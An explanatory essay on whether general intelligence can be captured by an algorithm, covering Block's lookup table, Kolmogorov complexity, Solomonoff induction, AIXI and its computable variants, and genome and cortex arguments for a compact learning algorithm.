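# Is there an algorithm for general intelligence, and how definite must a procedure be to count as one?

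## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones that neither the learner's design nor its training prepared it for. Humans have far more of it than other animals do. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, and neither could learn to do what the other does, whereas people can study both without having an instinct for either. An algorithm is, roughly, a finite list of exact steps that anybody could follow without using judgement. Whether someone could write down general intelligence as an algorithm is an old question in computer science and philosophy. The answer also bears on whether artificial intelligence (AI) still lacks anything and, if so, whether it needs a new idea or just more computing power.

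### Generality as a property of a procedure

Generality, in the sense that matters here, is a property of the procedure itself, and the test is how the procedure handles a job that nobody built it to do. Doing many jobs is not enough. Suppose a company bundles a chess engine, a translator and a spam filter into one program. The company could add thirty more jobs, but its engineers would have to do new work for each one.

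*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses multiplication as an example. A table of all products of one-digit numbers has 100 entries, a table for two-digit numbers has about 10,000, and one for three-digit numbers has about a million. The method taught at school needs only the small table and some rules for carrying, which take roughly 800 bits to describe by Choi's count, and it multiplies numbers of any length. Choi proposes that a system "memorizes" when its description has to grow along with its range of answers, and "knows" when its description stays fixed while the range grows without limit. This is debatable as a definition of intelligence, since the school method meets it and few people would call that method intelligent, but it does make precise what it means for a procedure itself to be general. A generally intelligent procedure would need something like the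 same property across subjects, so that nobody has to add new rules when the subject changes from multiplication to plumbing.

IQ scores measure something other than generality. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he inferred a common factor behind the scores, now known as *g*. That factor ranks people against other people, but it doesn't explain how any of them learn French or algebra. Generality is also separate from human-level ability. A system could be worse than most people at everything and still be general if it could learn new subjects by itself.

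### Algorithms, machines and trained models

The usual textbook account of an algorithm is Donald Knuth's, in InformIT's *The Art of Computer Programming*. He gives five conditions:

1. Finiteness: the procedure always stops after a finite number of steps.
2. Definiteness: every step specifies exactly what to do in every case.
3. Input: the procedure takes zero or more quantities from specified sets.
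4. Output: it produces one or more quantities that stand in a specified relation to the inputs.
5. Effectiveness: each operation is basic enough that a person could do it exactly, in finite time, with pencil and paper.

Knuth's example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeatedly divides the previous divisor by the latest remainder until the remainder is zero. For 544 and 119 the remainders are 68, 51, 17 and 0, so the answer is 17. A recipe fails the second condition, because "add a dash of salt" leaves the cook to decide where the salt goes. How strictly to apply that condition is part of the dispute over whether there is an algorithm for intelligence.

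Alan Turing had already given the idea a mathematical form in 1936. A Turing machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it, has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The current state and the symbol under the reading head settle what happens next: which symbol the machine prints, whether it moves, and which state it enters. Two states are enough to write 0101… forever. In the first, the machine prints 0, steps right and switches to the second, where it prints 1, steps right and switches back. (Because this machine never stops, Knuth would call its program a "computational method" and keep the word "algorithm" for procedures that finish.)

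Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any method a person could carry out with paper and pencil and no insight. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it. Nearly every modern computer is a physical machine with a similar design.

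A universal machine can run any program, but somebody has to supply one, and with none loaded the machine scores zero on Choi's measure. A general intelligence would have to come up with the program itself. The Church-Turing thesis is also narrower than its reputation suggests. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that Church and Turing were writing about human clerks who calculate by rote. They did not claim that everything a brain does is calculation of that kind, so a person can accept the thesis and still deny that any algorithm captures intelligence.

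Most current AI systems are neural networks, for which the word "algorithm" can refer to two different things. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. The weights start out more or less random, so the network's outputs are useless at first. Gradient descent is the standard way to improve the weights. The training code runs the network on some examples, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

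The learning procedure is the code that adjusts the weights. Programmers wrote it, and its core fits in a few hundred lines. The trained model is the program that results. It consists mainly of the final weights, which nobody wrote and which number on the order of 10^12 for a large language model, by Choi's figure. When one person says the algorithm behind a chatbot is simple and another replies that no one understands it, both can be right, because the first usually means the learning procedure and the second the trained model.

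### Why the bare question has a trivial answer

If the question is only whether an algorithm exists that behaves intelligently, the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* provides an easy argument that one does. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is huge but finite. Suppose a team of programmers goes through all of them and prepares one sensible reply to everything a questioner could type at each point, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the replies in a branching tree. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the stored reply. Every reply is sensible, yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the argument to behaviour in general. Sense organs could deliver their signals in small discrete steps without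 any loss that matters, so only finitely many sensory histories are possible in a finite period, and a big enough table could hold a response to each.

Block was arguing against behaviourism about intelligence, the idea that being intelligent is just having the capacity to respond sensibly. His machine matters here because it satisfies all five of Knuth's conditions. The search ends, every step is exact, and a patient person could do the matching by hand. So there is an algorithm for any behaviour of bounded length, but we learn nothing about intelligence from knowing that.

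Little has been gained, because the table would be impossibly large. If inputs are 1,000 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000 choices for each word, so the table needs 10,000^1000 = 10^4000 entries. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Reaching 10^4000 atoms would mean replacing every atom with a whole universe, then every atom in those universes with another, until the universes were nested fifty levels deep.

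Most of those inputs are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves an enormous number. Block considers an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10^15 of them make sense. At a hundred sentences per hour, that gives 10^1500 hour-long conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts more carefully and finds about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn of up to 500 characters. He puts the full tree, at fifty exchanges, at about 10^17,500 nodes. (Fifty rounds of 10^367 multiply out to about 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Block answers all such estimates by saying that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a fair defence of his argument, but it doesn't help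 anyone who wants to build a machine.

The table also works only for tests up to a fixed length. Choi points out that a questioner can ask for the product of any two numbers, and no finite table covers the infinitely many questions of this kind. Block had already replied to a version of this objection by arguing that people die and nobody could sit through a five-hundred-year test, so a machine that only has to match a person can have a limit too.

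McDermott's more interesting complaint is about where the table's entries come from. If a vast team of scriptwriters writes them, the scriptwriters did the thinking. The alternative is that a program mechanically expands a working computational model of a mind into a table. In that case, McDermott argues, the table is just an optimised version of the model, and anyone who credits the model with intelligence has no good reason to deny it to the table. Many people will not accept that conclusion, but he is surely right that someone or something has to work out the intelligent responses before the table can exist.

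### Short, affordable, findable

People want to know whether there is a short algorithm for general intelligence that someone could find and run in practice.

Kolmogorov complexity gives "short" an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols, K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }, where U is a universal Turing machine, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length. A million repetitions of "01" have a tiny complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since nothing much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. (The choice of universal machine shifts the values by at most a constant.)

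Asking whether intelligence has a short algorithm amounts to asking how far the table of 10^4000 entries can be compressed. If a program of modest length could give Aunt Bertha's replies, a slightly longer program could generate the whole table by running the first one on every possible input. The table's Kolmogorov complexity would then be modest too, despite its size. If no program of modest length can give her replies, the table has no short description.

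The same reasoning applies to neural networks. A trained model with a trillion weights can't be more complex than the learning procedure, the training data and any random numbers used in training put together, because those are enough to reproduce it. The learning procedure is short, but the data is a sizeable fraction of everything people have written, so whether a neural network counts as a "short" algorithm depends a good deal on whether the description includes the data. Michael Nielsen sets the limit for "short" at a thousand lines of code in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the older online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He doubts that anyone will ever find an intelligent program that short, though he thinks researchers should work as if they might.

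An algorithm can be short and still useless. Knuth mentions one that would determine whether White can always win at chess. It is known and finite, but nobody alive will see it finish. Block describes a machine that imitates a person by computing the paths of all the particles in that person's body. Unlike the table, this machine's demands don't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer, since each further minute takes about as much computation as the last. But even one minute may take more computation than any possible computer could perform.

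Finding the algorithm is a separate difficulty. A thousand lines of forty characters come to 320,000 bits, so a blind search through programs of that length would have to cover 2^320,000 candidates, or roughly 10^96,000. That is far more work than writing out the table. Finding a short algorithm for intelligence will therefore take either insight or a guided search, such as gradient descent or, more loosely, the evolution of the brain.

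### Five views, and what hangs on them

Some theorists hold that an exact algorithm for general intelligence already exists on paper but that no physical computer could run it. Others expect that a compact, workable algorithm exists but nobody has found it yet. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought there was no single algorithm to find, because he saw intelligence as a large collection of different mechanisms. Many current neural network researchers believe that a simple learning procedure is enough, given sufficient data and computation. Some philosophers and mathematicians deny that any algorithm, however long, could capture intelligence.

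These views lead to different expectations about AI. If a simple learning procedure is enough, what remains is mostly to scale up the same method with more computation, more data and larger networks, and an outsider can roughly follow progress by watching what companies spend. If a compact algorithm is still missing, the field needs a new idea about how to learn or think, which scaling existing methods would not supply. Spending is then a poor guide to progress, and the idea might come from a small group with ordinary computers at a time nobody predicted. If Minsky is right, one should expect a long run of separate engineering problems, some much harder than others, rather than a single breakthrough or smooth improvement with scale. If the algorithm is known exactly but no one can run it, researchers still have to approximate it, which could require scale, new ideas or both. If no algorithm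 is enough, even a very capable AI system will at some point fail in a way that neither more money nor better programs can fix.

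## The view that an exact algorithm exists but cannot be run

Some theorists think general intelligence already has an exact mathematical definition. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a formula for predicting any sequence that a program could generate. Leonid Levin added a method for searching through programs to solve a problem. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's formula into AIXI, an agent that acts as well as predicts. AIXI can be written as a one-line equation, but no computer, however large, can run it. Hutter and Shane Legg then used the same mathematics to define intelligence.

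### Prediction by weighing programs

Infinitely many rules fit any finite sequence of data. After 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the rule might be "repeat 01 forever" or "print 01 four times, then print 1 forever". Solomonoff proposed treating each rule as a program, keeping every program whose output matches the data so far, and weighting each one by 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits.

Suppose the program for the first rule is 10 bits long and the program for the second is 20. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−20, so the first counts 2^10 = 1,024 times as much as the second. If these were the only two programs, the predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next symbol were 1, the first program would be ruled out and the second would have all the weight.

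The weights come from imagining a universal Turing machine that reads coin flips as its program. The chance of hitting on a particular 10-bit program by luck is 2^−10, so a program's weight is the chance that it turns up by accident. Adding these chances gives Solomonoff's prior:

M(x) = Σ_{p : U(p) = x…} 2^(−|p|)

Here x is the data, U is the universal machine, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and "x…" means any output that begins with x. The sum leaves out programs that only add unread bits to the end of a shorter one, so the total never exceeds 1. The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) bases the prior on Occam's razor, which Hutter takes to mean that simple data should count as more plausible in advance than complex data.

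To predict, one divides. The probability that the next symbol is 1, given x, is M(x1)/M(x).

If a program of K bits generates the sequence, this predictor makes at most K mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. The program always matches the data, so M assigns every stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−K. That probability is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor assigned to each symbol. When the predictor predicts the wrong symbol, it assigns the right one a probability of one half or less, so each mistake at least halves the product. Since the product can't go below 2^−K, there can be at most K mistakes. For a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 1,000 mistakes.

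Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences that involve chance. The predictor's probabilities converge on the true probabilities, provided some program can compute them.

### Adding action and reward

A predictor only watches. Hutter's agent works in cycles: it takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called a reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, choosing well would be a matter of calculation. It could go through every possible course of events and take the action with the highest expected total. Hutter's step was to put Solomonoff's weighting in the place of that knowledge. In slightly simplified notation, AIXI's action in cycle k is:

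aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−|q|)

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle whose reward counts.
- aₖ is the action in cycle k. The expression "arg max" picks out the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible.
- eₖ is what comes back in cycle k, consisting of an observation and the reward rₖ.
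- q is a program that plays the part of the environment. It reads actions and prints observations and rewards. U is the universal machine that runs q, and |q| is the length of q in bits.
- The last sum adds up the weights of every q that would have produced the agent's actual history and would go on to produce the imagined future.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward in that imagined future.
- The sums over eₖ to eₘ average over what might happen, and each "max" picks the best action. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.

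AIXI explores even though its equation has no term for curiosity. Suppose it has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives either 1 every time or nothing ever, and the chance of the good case, calculated from the surviving programs, is 40%. With one press left, A is better, since 0.5 beats 0.4. With ten presses left, sticking to A yields 5. Trying B first yields 10 if B is good, and 4.5 if it isn't and the agent goes back to A. The average is 6.7, so AIXI tries B. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, adds that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

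### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for any machine. A relative score such as IQ wouldn't do, because machines could differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. They settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, π is the policy, meaning the agent's complete rule for choosing actions, and ν is an environment. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the agent's average success over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight.

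AIXI has the highest possible score because its equation maximises this average. It isn't the best in every environment. A ready-made chess program would presumably beat a newly started AIXI at chess, but would do badly almost everywhere else. AIXI comes close to being a procedure that is itself general, since it starts with no knowledge of its environment and has to learn what to do in each one.

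Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that the weighting lets the theory avoid the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. The weighting also invites the complaint that people live in one particular world and have little use for an average over all computable ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that narrowing the set of worlds would require strong assumptions about which of them matter. That is true, but engineers make such assumptions all the time, usually with good reason.

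### Why no computer can run it

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs ever print x. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, others run forever and print nothing, and no general procedure can tell the two kinds apart (the halting problem).

A computer can still approach M(x) from below. It can run a few programs for a few steps, then more programs for more steps, and add a program's weight to the total whenever that program prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below it still is. AIXI is harder to compute because it has to compare such values, and the better-looking of two actions with close values may keep changing as the estimates improve. The AIXI equation isn't an algorithm by Knuth's conditions, because no one could finish its steps in finite time.

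### What the computable versions cost

Levin's universal search, from 1973, is a version of this kind of idea that can run on a real machine. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each a share of computing time equal to its weight, and checks their output.

A 50-bit program gets about one step in every 2^50, or roughly 10^15. If that program would solve the problem in a million steps by itself, the search finds the solution after about 10^15 × 10^6 = 10^21 steps. A supercomputer that does 10^18 steps a second could finish in under twenty minutes. If the program were 100 bits long and also needed a million steps, the same supercomputer would take about 40 billion years. Even a program for the school method of multiplication is roughly 800 bits long by Choi's count.

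In theory, Levin search is close to ideal. The factor of 2^50 depends only on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem, so for large enough problems the search is within a constant factor of the best program. But a constant this large makes the search too slow to run in practice.

Hutter did something similar for agents. His AIXItl is a computable relative of AIXI in which the user sets a maximum program length l, a maximum running time t per cycle, and a length for mathematical proofs. It works like this:

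1. Go through every string of bits of the chosen proof length. Keep the strings that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates the reward its own choices will bring.
2. Discard any of those programs that are longer than l.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. A program that runs out of time gets an estimate of zero.
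4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, record the result, and go back to step 3.

Without the proofs, a useless program could win every round by printing a huge estimate. Hutter shows that with them, AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl is also short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits. Hutter concludes that if some program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, within the same time up to an "(unfortunately very large) constant factor".

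Unlike AIXI, AIXItl is a finite list of exact steps, and a computer could finish each cycle. So there is a short, definite procedure for general intelligence if some program within the limits is generally intelligent and its estimates can be proved valid within them. This could reasonably satisfy anyone who only wants to know whether a short algorithm exists.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, and the set-up takes even longer because it searches for proofs, which Hutter expects to be much longer than the programs they are about. Even if 1,000 bits were enough for a proof, step 1 would mean checking about 10^301 strings. The guarantee also has gaps, because AIXItl passes over a program that acts brilliantly but can't justify its estimates, and may switch programs halfway through a plan, much as if a new player took over a chess game.

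*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could run in practice. The fuller account, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), appeared in a journal in 2011. The approximation makes two large simplifications. It considers only rules in which the next bit depends on a limited number of preceding bits, rather than all programs, and averages over these rules efficiently using context tree weighting. It also uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample possible futures instead of considering them all, spending more effort on the promising ones.

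The resulting program learned noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and a simplified Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. It started each game without knowing the rules, and learning all four with one program shows a modest kind of generality. But the games were small even by the standards of 2011, and the first cut removed most of what made AIXI universal. For example, a rule that looks back a fixed number of bits can't express long multiplication once the numbers are big enough.

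### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that, at least in one natural sense, no predictor that a computer can run is both nearly as general and nearly as simple as Solomonoff's. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

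For any computable predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every symbol. A program runs p to see which symbol it predicts first, prints the opposite, feeds that symbol back to p, and repeats. The sequence still has a simple description, because the program that generates it is just p with a few extra lines. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most that of p plus a small constant.

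Suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence built from p can't be one of these, so its complexity is greater than n. Apart from the small constant, p is at least as complex as that sequence, so p's complexity must also be about n or more. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must therefore be highly complex itself. The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's formula, but only because the formula is uncomputable, so no program can run it and print the opposite of what it predicts.

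Predictors this powerful do exist. Legg constructs one for every n, with a complexity only slightly above n. But he also proves that beyond some value of n, which he estimates to be on the order of 1,000, no one can prove that any particular program is one of them. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs, find it and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg concludes that past some point the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

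The theorem restricts short algorithms for intelligence less than it first appears to, because another result in the same paper shows that only sequences that take extremely long to generate require a complex predictor. If a program can produce the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n, then a single short predictor can learn the sequence. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first one, in a fixed order, that matches the data. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a thousand-line program that learns whatever people can learn, since people have little use for sequences that no computer could produce in the lifetime of the universe. The obstacle is again time, since Legg's short predictor needs up to about 5 × 10^30 steps to predict the fifty-first symbol.

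### The choice of reference machine

All these formulas depend on the choice of universal machine U, and there are infinitely many. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program. If that program is 200 bits long, the limit on mistakes goes up by at most 200.

Unlike a predictor, AIXI has to choose what to try, and no such guarantee holds for it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start with any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing. They describe an environment that acts normally while the agent sticks to this routine, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure, which they call hell. They choose a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI gives it a high probability from the start.

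AIXI could find out whether hell is real only by departing from the routine. Suppose the odds in favour of hell are ten to one, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Even if a departure would earn a perfect score without hell, its expected value is at most 1/11. AIXI will therefore keep to any routine that it expects to earn more than a tenth of the maximum, and it will never get evidence that changes the odds. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the routine predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, so AIXI keeps getting only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half right on average.

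The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem, since it also depends on U. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum on some universal machine. AIXI is also often described as Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property is not a reason to prefer AIXI.

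Nobody has defined "natural" well enough to justify rejecting the rigged machines as artificial and choosing a natural one instead. Hutter had suggested requiring short translations to and from a reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. Judging from the paper's figures, this requirement also wouldn't rule out every rigged machine. At odds of ten to one, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about four extra bits to run on the rigged one. A translation in the other direction has to describe the routine, but a routine like "do nothing" has a very short description.

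A different reply is to make the agent explore more. The mathematician Tor Lattimore designed such an agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine one picks. But it does this by taking exploratory actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also fall into a trap and then count as optimal, because no better action is available from then on.

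Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. That seems right, because every learner has to start with some bias, and it would have been strange if mathematics alone could supply the correct one. But a paper Hutter co-wrote refuted the unqualified claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible.

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to avoid both the uncomputability and the dependence on U by no longer judging explanations by how short their programs are. He instead prefers the "weakest" set of rules that fits the examples, meaning the one that applies to the widest range of tasks. The rules of chess are weak in this sense because they hold in every game, whereas a list of past games consists of rules that each fit only one. If the number of possible rules is finite, a computer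 can find the weakest set, and in Bennett's experiments choosing it worked better than choosing the shortest description. He acknowledges that the search is computationally complex and would in practice need additional assumptions about the subject.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI's equation also assumes that nothing in the environment can change how AIXI makes its decisions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches what happens but doesn't think that the game is simulating the player. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world, where somebody can damage it, unplug it or edit its code.

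AIXI's learning guarantees also don't apply when the environment contains another AIXI. AIXI considers only environments that a program could generate or at least approximate from below, and no such program can produce AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first one considers.

In one of several proposed repairs to AIXI, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave it access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines, including machines that consult the same device. An agent with such an oracle belongs to the same class as the environments it reasons about, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because an ordinary program can approximate it more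 closely the longer it runs, but they consider its assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation.

Wyeth and Hutter also examined a more direct repair, joint AIXI, which predicts the agent's own actions by the same rules as everything else. In one simple environment, the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. A person would notice this quickly, but they prove that for some sequences of actions the predictor never becomes reliably confident of it. An adversary has to choose those actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them by itself. They also found that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

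*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a framework for environments that can include other universal agents, and Genewein and colleagues credit it with addressing both problems. So theorists are making progress on the objection about embedding, but this does not reduce the computation needed to run these agents.

### A definition of the target

Hutter described AIXI fairly modestly, as a suggestion for how to define the problem of AI mathematically. He observed that unlimited computing power would make playing perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem of driving a car is. He thought the problem of AI as a whole had not been stated exactly either.

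It is valuable as a definition because it puts learning, planning and exploration into one formula and shows that none of them needs a separate principle if computation is unlimited. That is evidence against the idea that general intelligence is too vague or varied to define exactly. But an engineer can't work out what to build from a definition of success alone. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately yield a design for a modern engine, and they concede that modern AI has arguably not come mainly from this theory. They see a possible link, since training a large network to predict text can count as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but they call the arguments for taking that approach to its limit incomplete and inconclusive.

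Like AIXI, the Legg–Hutter score is uncomputable, so an engineer can't measure exactly how close a program comes to the ideal. The engineer can only estimate the score by testing the program in a sample of environments, after choosing a reference machine that determines how much each environment counts.

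## The view that a compact, workable algorithm is still to be found

AIXI needs unlimited computation, but the human brain can learn French, algebra and plumbing with a limited amount. Some researchers infer that somebody could write down the physical process that produces this general intelligence as a compact algorithm. They disagree about whether one idea is missing or several, and their evidence comes mostly from biology.

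### The human example

Michael Nielsen uses the history of science in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* to argue that the variety of human thought is no reason to rule out a simple explanation of it. In the sixteenth century the stars, planets and comets appeared to move in such different ways that it would have been foolish to expect one explanation for all of them. Newton's theory of gravity later explained all these motions, and the tides as well. Nielsen also cites chemistry and evolution. His point is fair, but the examples show only that such explanations are possible, since people remember the successes of simple theories and forget the many things that remained complicated.

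In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) makes the bolder claim that humans have a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, lack. One of his tests is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. Groups of people do this without an outside intelligence assigning tasks and keeping the project on track. Byrnes expects that language models will never do it without human help, however much their developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for that prediction in the essay.

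Byrnes puts a lot of weight on how much humans have done with a single, unmodified brain design. They invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. With the same brain design, a person can get much better at piloting a new kind of remote-controlled robot after a few hours of trying the controls. Byrnes expects a future AI design to work the same way, with each copy teaching itself whatever job it takes on.

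This describes the target well. If the brain works by computation, this also shows that some algorithm can reach the target with a feasible amount of computation, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is short.

### What the genome limits

The usual argument for a short algorithm is that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in human DNA. The genome has about 3.2 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters, so two bits are enough to record it, and the whole genome comes to at most 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. At forty characters per line, that is at most 20 million lines of code. This would be a very large program, but companies write and maintain programs of that size.

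Nielsen estimates that an adult brain has 100 trillion connections between neurons, and that describing each with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits. That is roughly ten million times what the genome can hold, so the genome can't contain a list of connections. It has to contain something more like a building plan and some rules for learning, and the rest of the wiring comes from growth and experience.

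Nielsen tries to lower the limit by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of the difference concerns the brain. This leaves 125 million bits, equivalent to about 25 million words of English, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. He guesses that those bits contain the most interesting principles of human thought.

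This step is weak because we can't tell how long two programs are from a small difference between them. A programmer could change one number in a huge program and get very different behaviour. If humans mostly have a larger version of the chimpanzee's brain, the important principles are in the DNA that both species share. Nielsen recognises this possibility and admits that he is siding with "conventional human chauvinism".

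The figure for the whole genome is more solid, but it also limits less than people tend to assume:

- It is a ceiling, and the true figure could be much lower. In the discussion of *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, one side claims that most of the genome is repetitive and almost certainly junk. A commenter with a background in the life sciences replies that much of this DNA controls when genes are active.
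- It leaves out everything a person learns. A newborn's genome contains no French or algebra, just as the code that trains a neural network contains none of the trained model's knowledge.
- It leaves out the cell that reads the DNA. In the terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a growing embryo is the reference machine here, and an ordinary computer would need a translation. Simulating the chemistry would be hopelessly slow, so a workable program would have to get the same result in some other way, and nothing guarantees that it would fit into 800 megabytes.

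The limit is also compatible with nearly every view of intelligence. Twenty million lines could easily hold hundreds of separate mechanisms of the kind Minsky had in mind. The code that trains today's neural networks is also far below the limit, so the genome gives no reason to think that this code lacks anything. The calculation does rule out the idea that the inborn part of intelligence is anywhere near as complicated as the adult brain looks.

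### A uniform cortex with specialised regions

A more direct argument comes from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers that have their own types of neuron and patterns of connection. He thinks the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random, and that it is the main source of human intelligence. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered how uniform the cortex is. It contrasts the idea with the "evolved modularity" view, which holds that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and that general learning, if it exists at all, happens only in particular modules.

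In the best-known experiment on the subject, published in *Nature* in April 2000, a team led by Mriganka Sur operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. In a normal visual cortex, neurons that respond to lines at the same angle sit together in columns, and the columns form an orderly map. Nielsen reports that similar columns and a similar but messier map began to form in the ferrets' auditory cortex. The team also trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights from different directions, and the results suggested that the animals could see, at least crudely, using their auditory cortex.

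So the visual cortex is visual at least partly because of the signal it gets. Nielsen calls the result astonishing but treats it as limited evidence, because the tests covered only very rough aspects of vision. The experiment also moved a signal only from one sensory area to another, so it doesn't show whether the areas that handle planning or language learn by the same rules.

On the other side, there is a lot of evidence that brain regions specialise. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* describes how stimulating one spot in the brain may make a patient feel something in the left foot, and how the map from spots to body parts is much the same in every patient. Damage to a particular area also tends to take away the same abilities in different people. Nielsen lists behaviours that psychologists have found in all human cultures, including music, dance, swearing, pronouns and verbs. Some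 researchers conclude that evolution wired many special behaviours into particular parts of the brain, and that each needs its own explanation.

Consistent maps are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The nerve from the foot arrives at about the same place in everyone's cortex, so even a completely uniform learner would develop a foot area there, and damage to it would cause the same loss in everyone. The maps therefore show that the wiring into the cortex is inborn, which people on both sides can accept. The universal behaviours are harder to explain this way, although people everywhere also have similar bodies and face similar problems. Nielsen answers that different regions could arise from common principles, much as comets and planets obey the same law of gravity, and he thinks nobody has argued convincingly against that.

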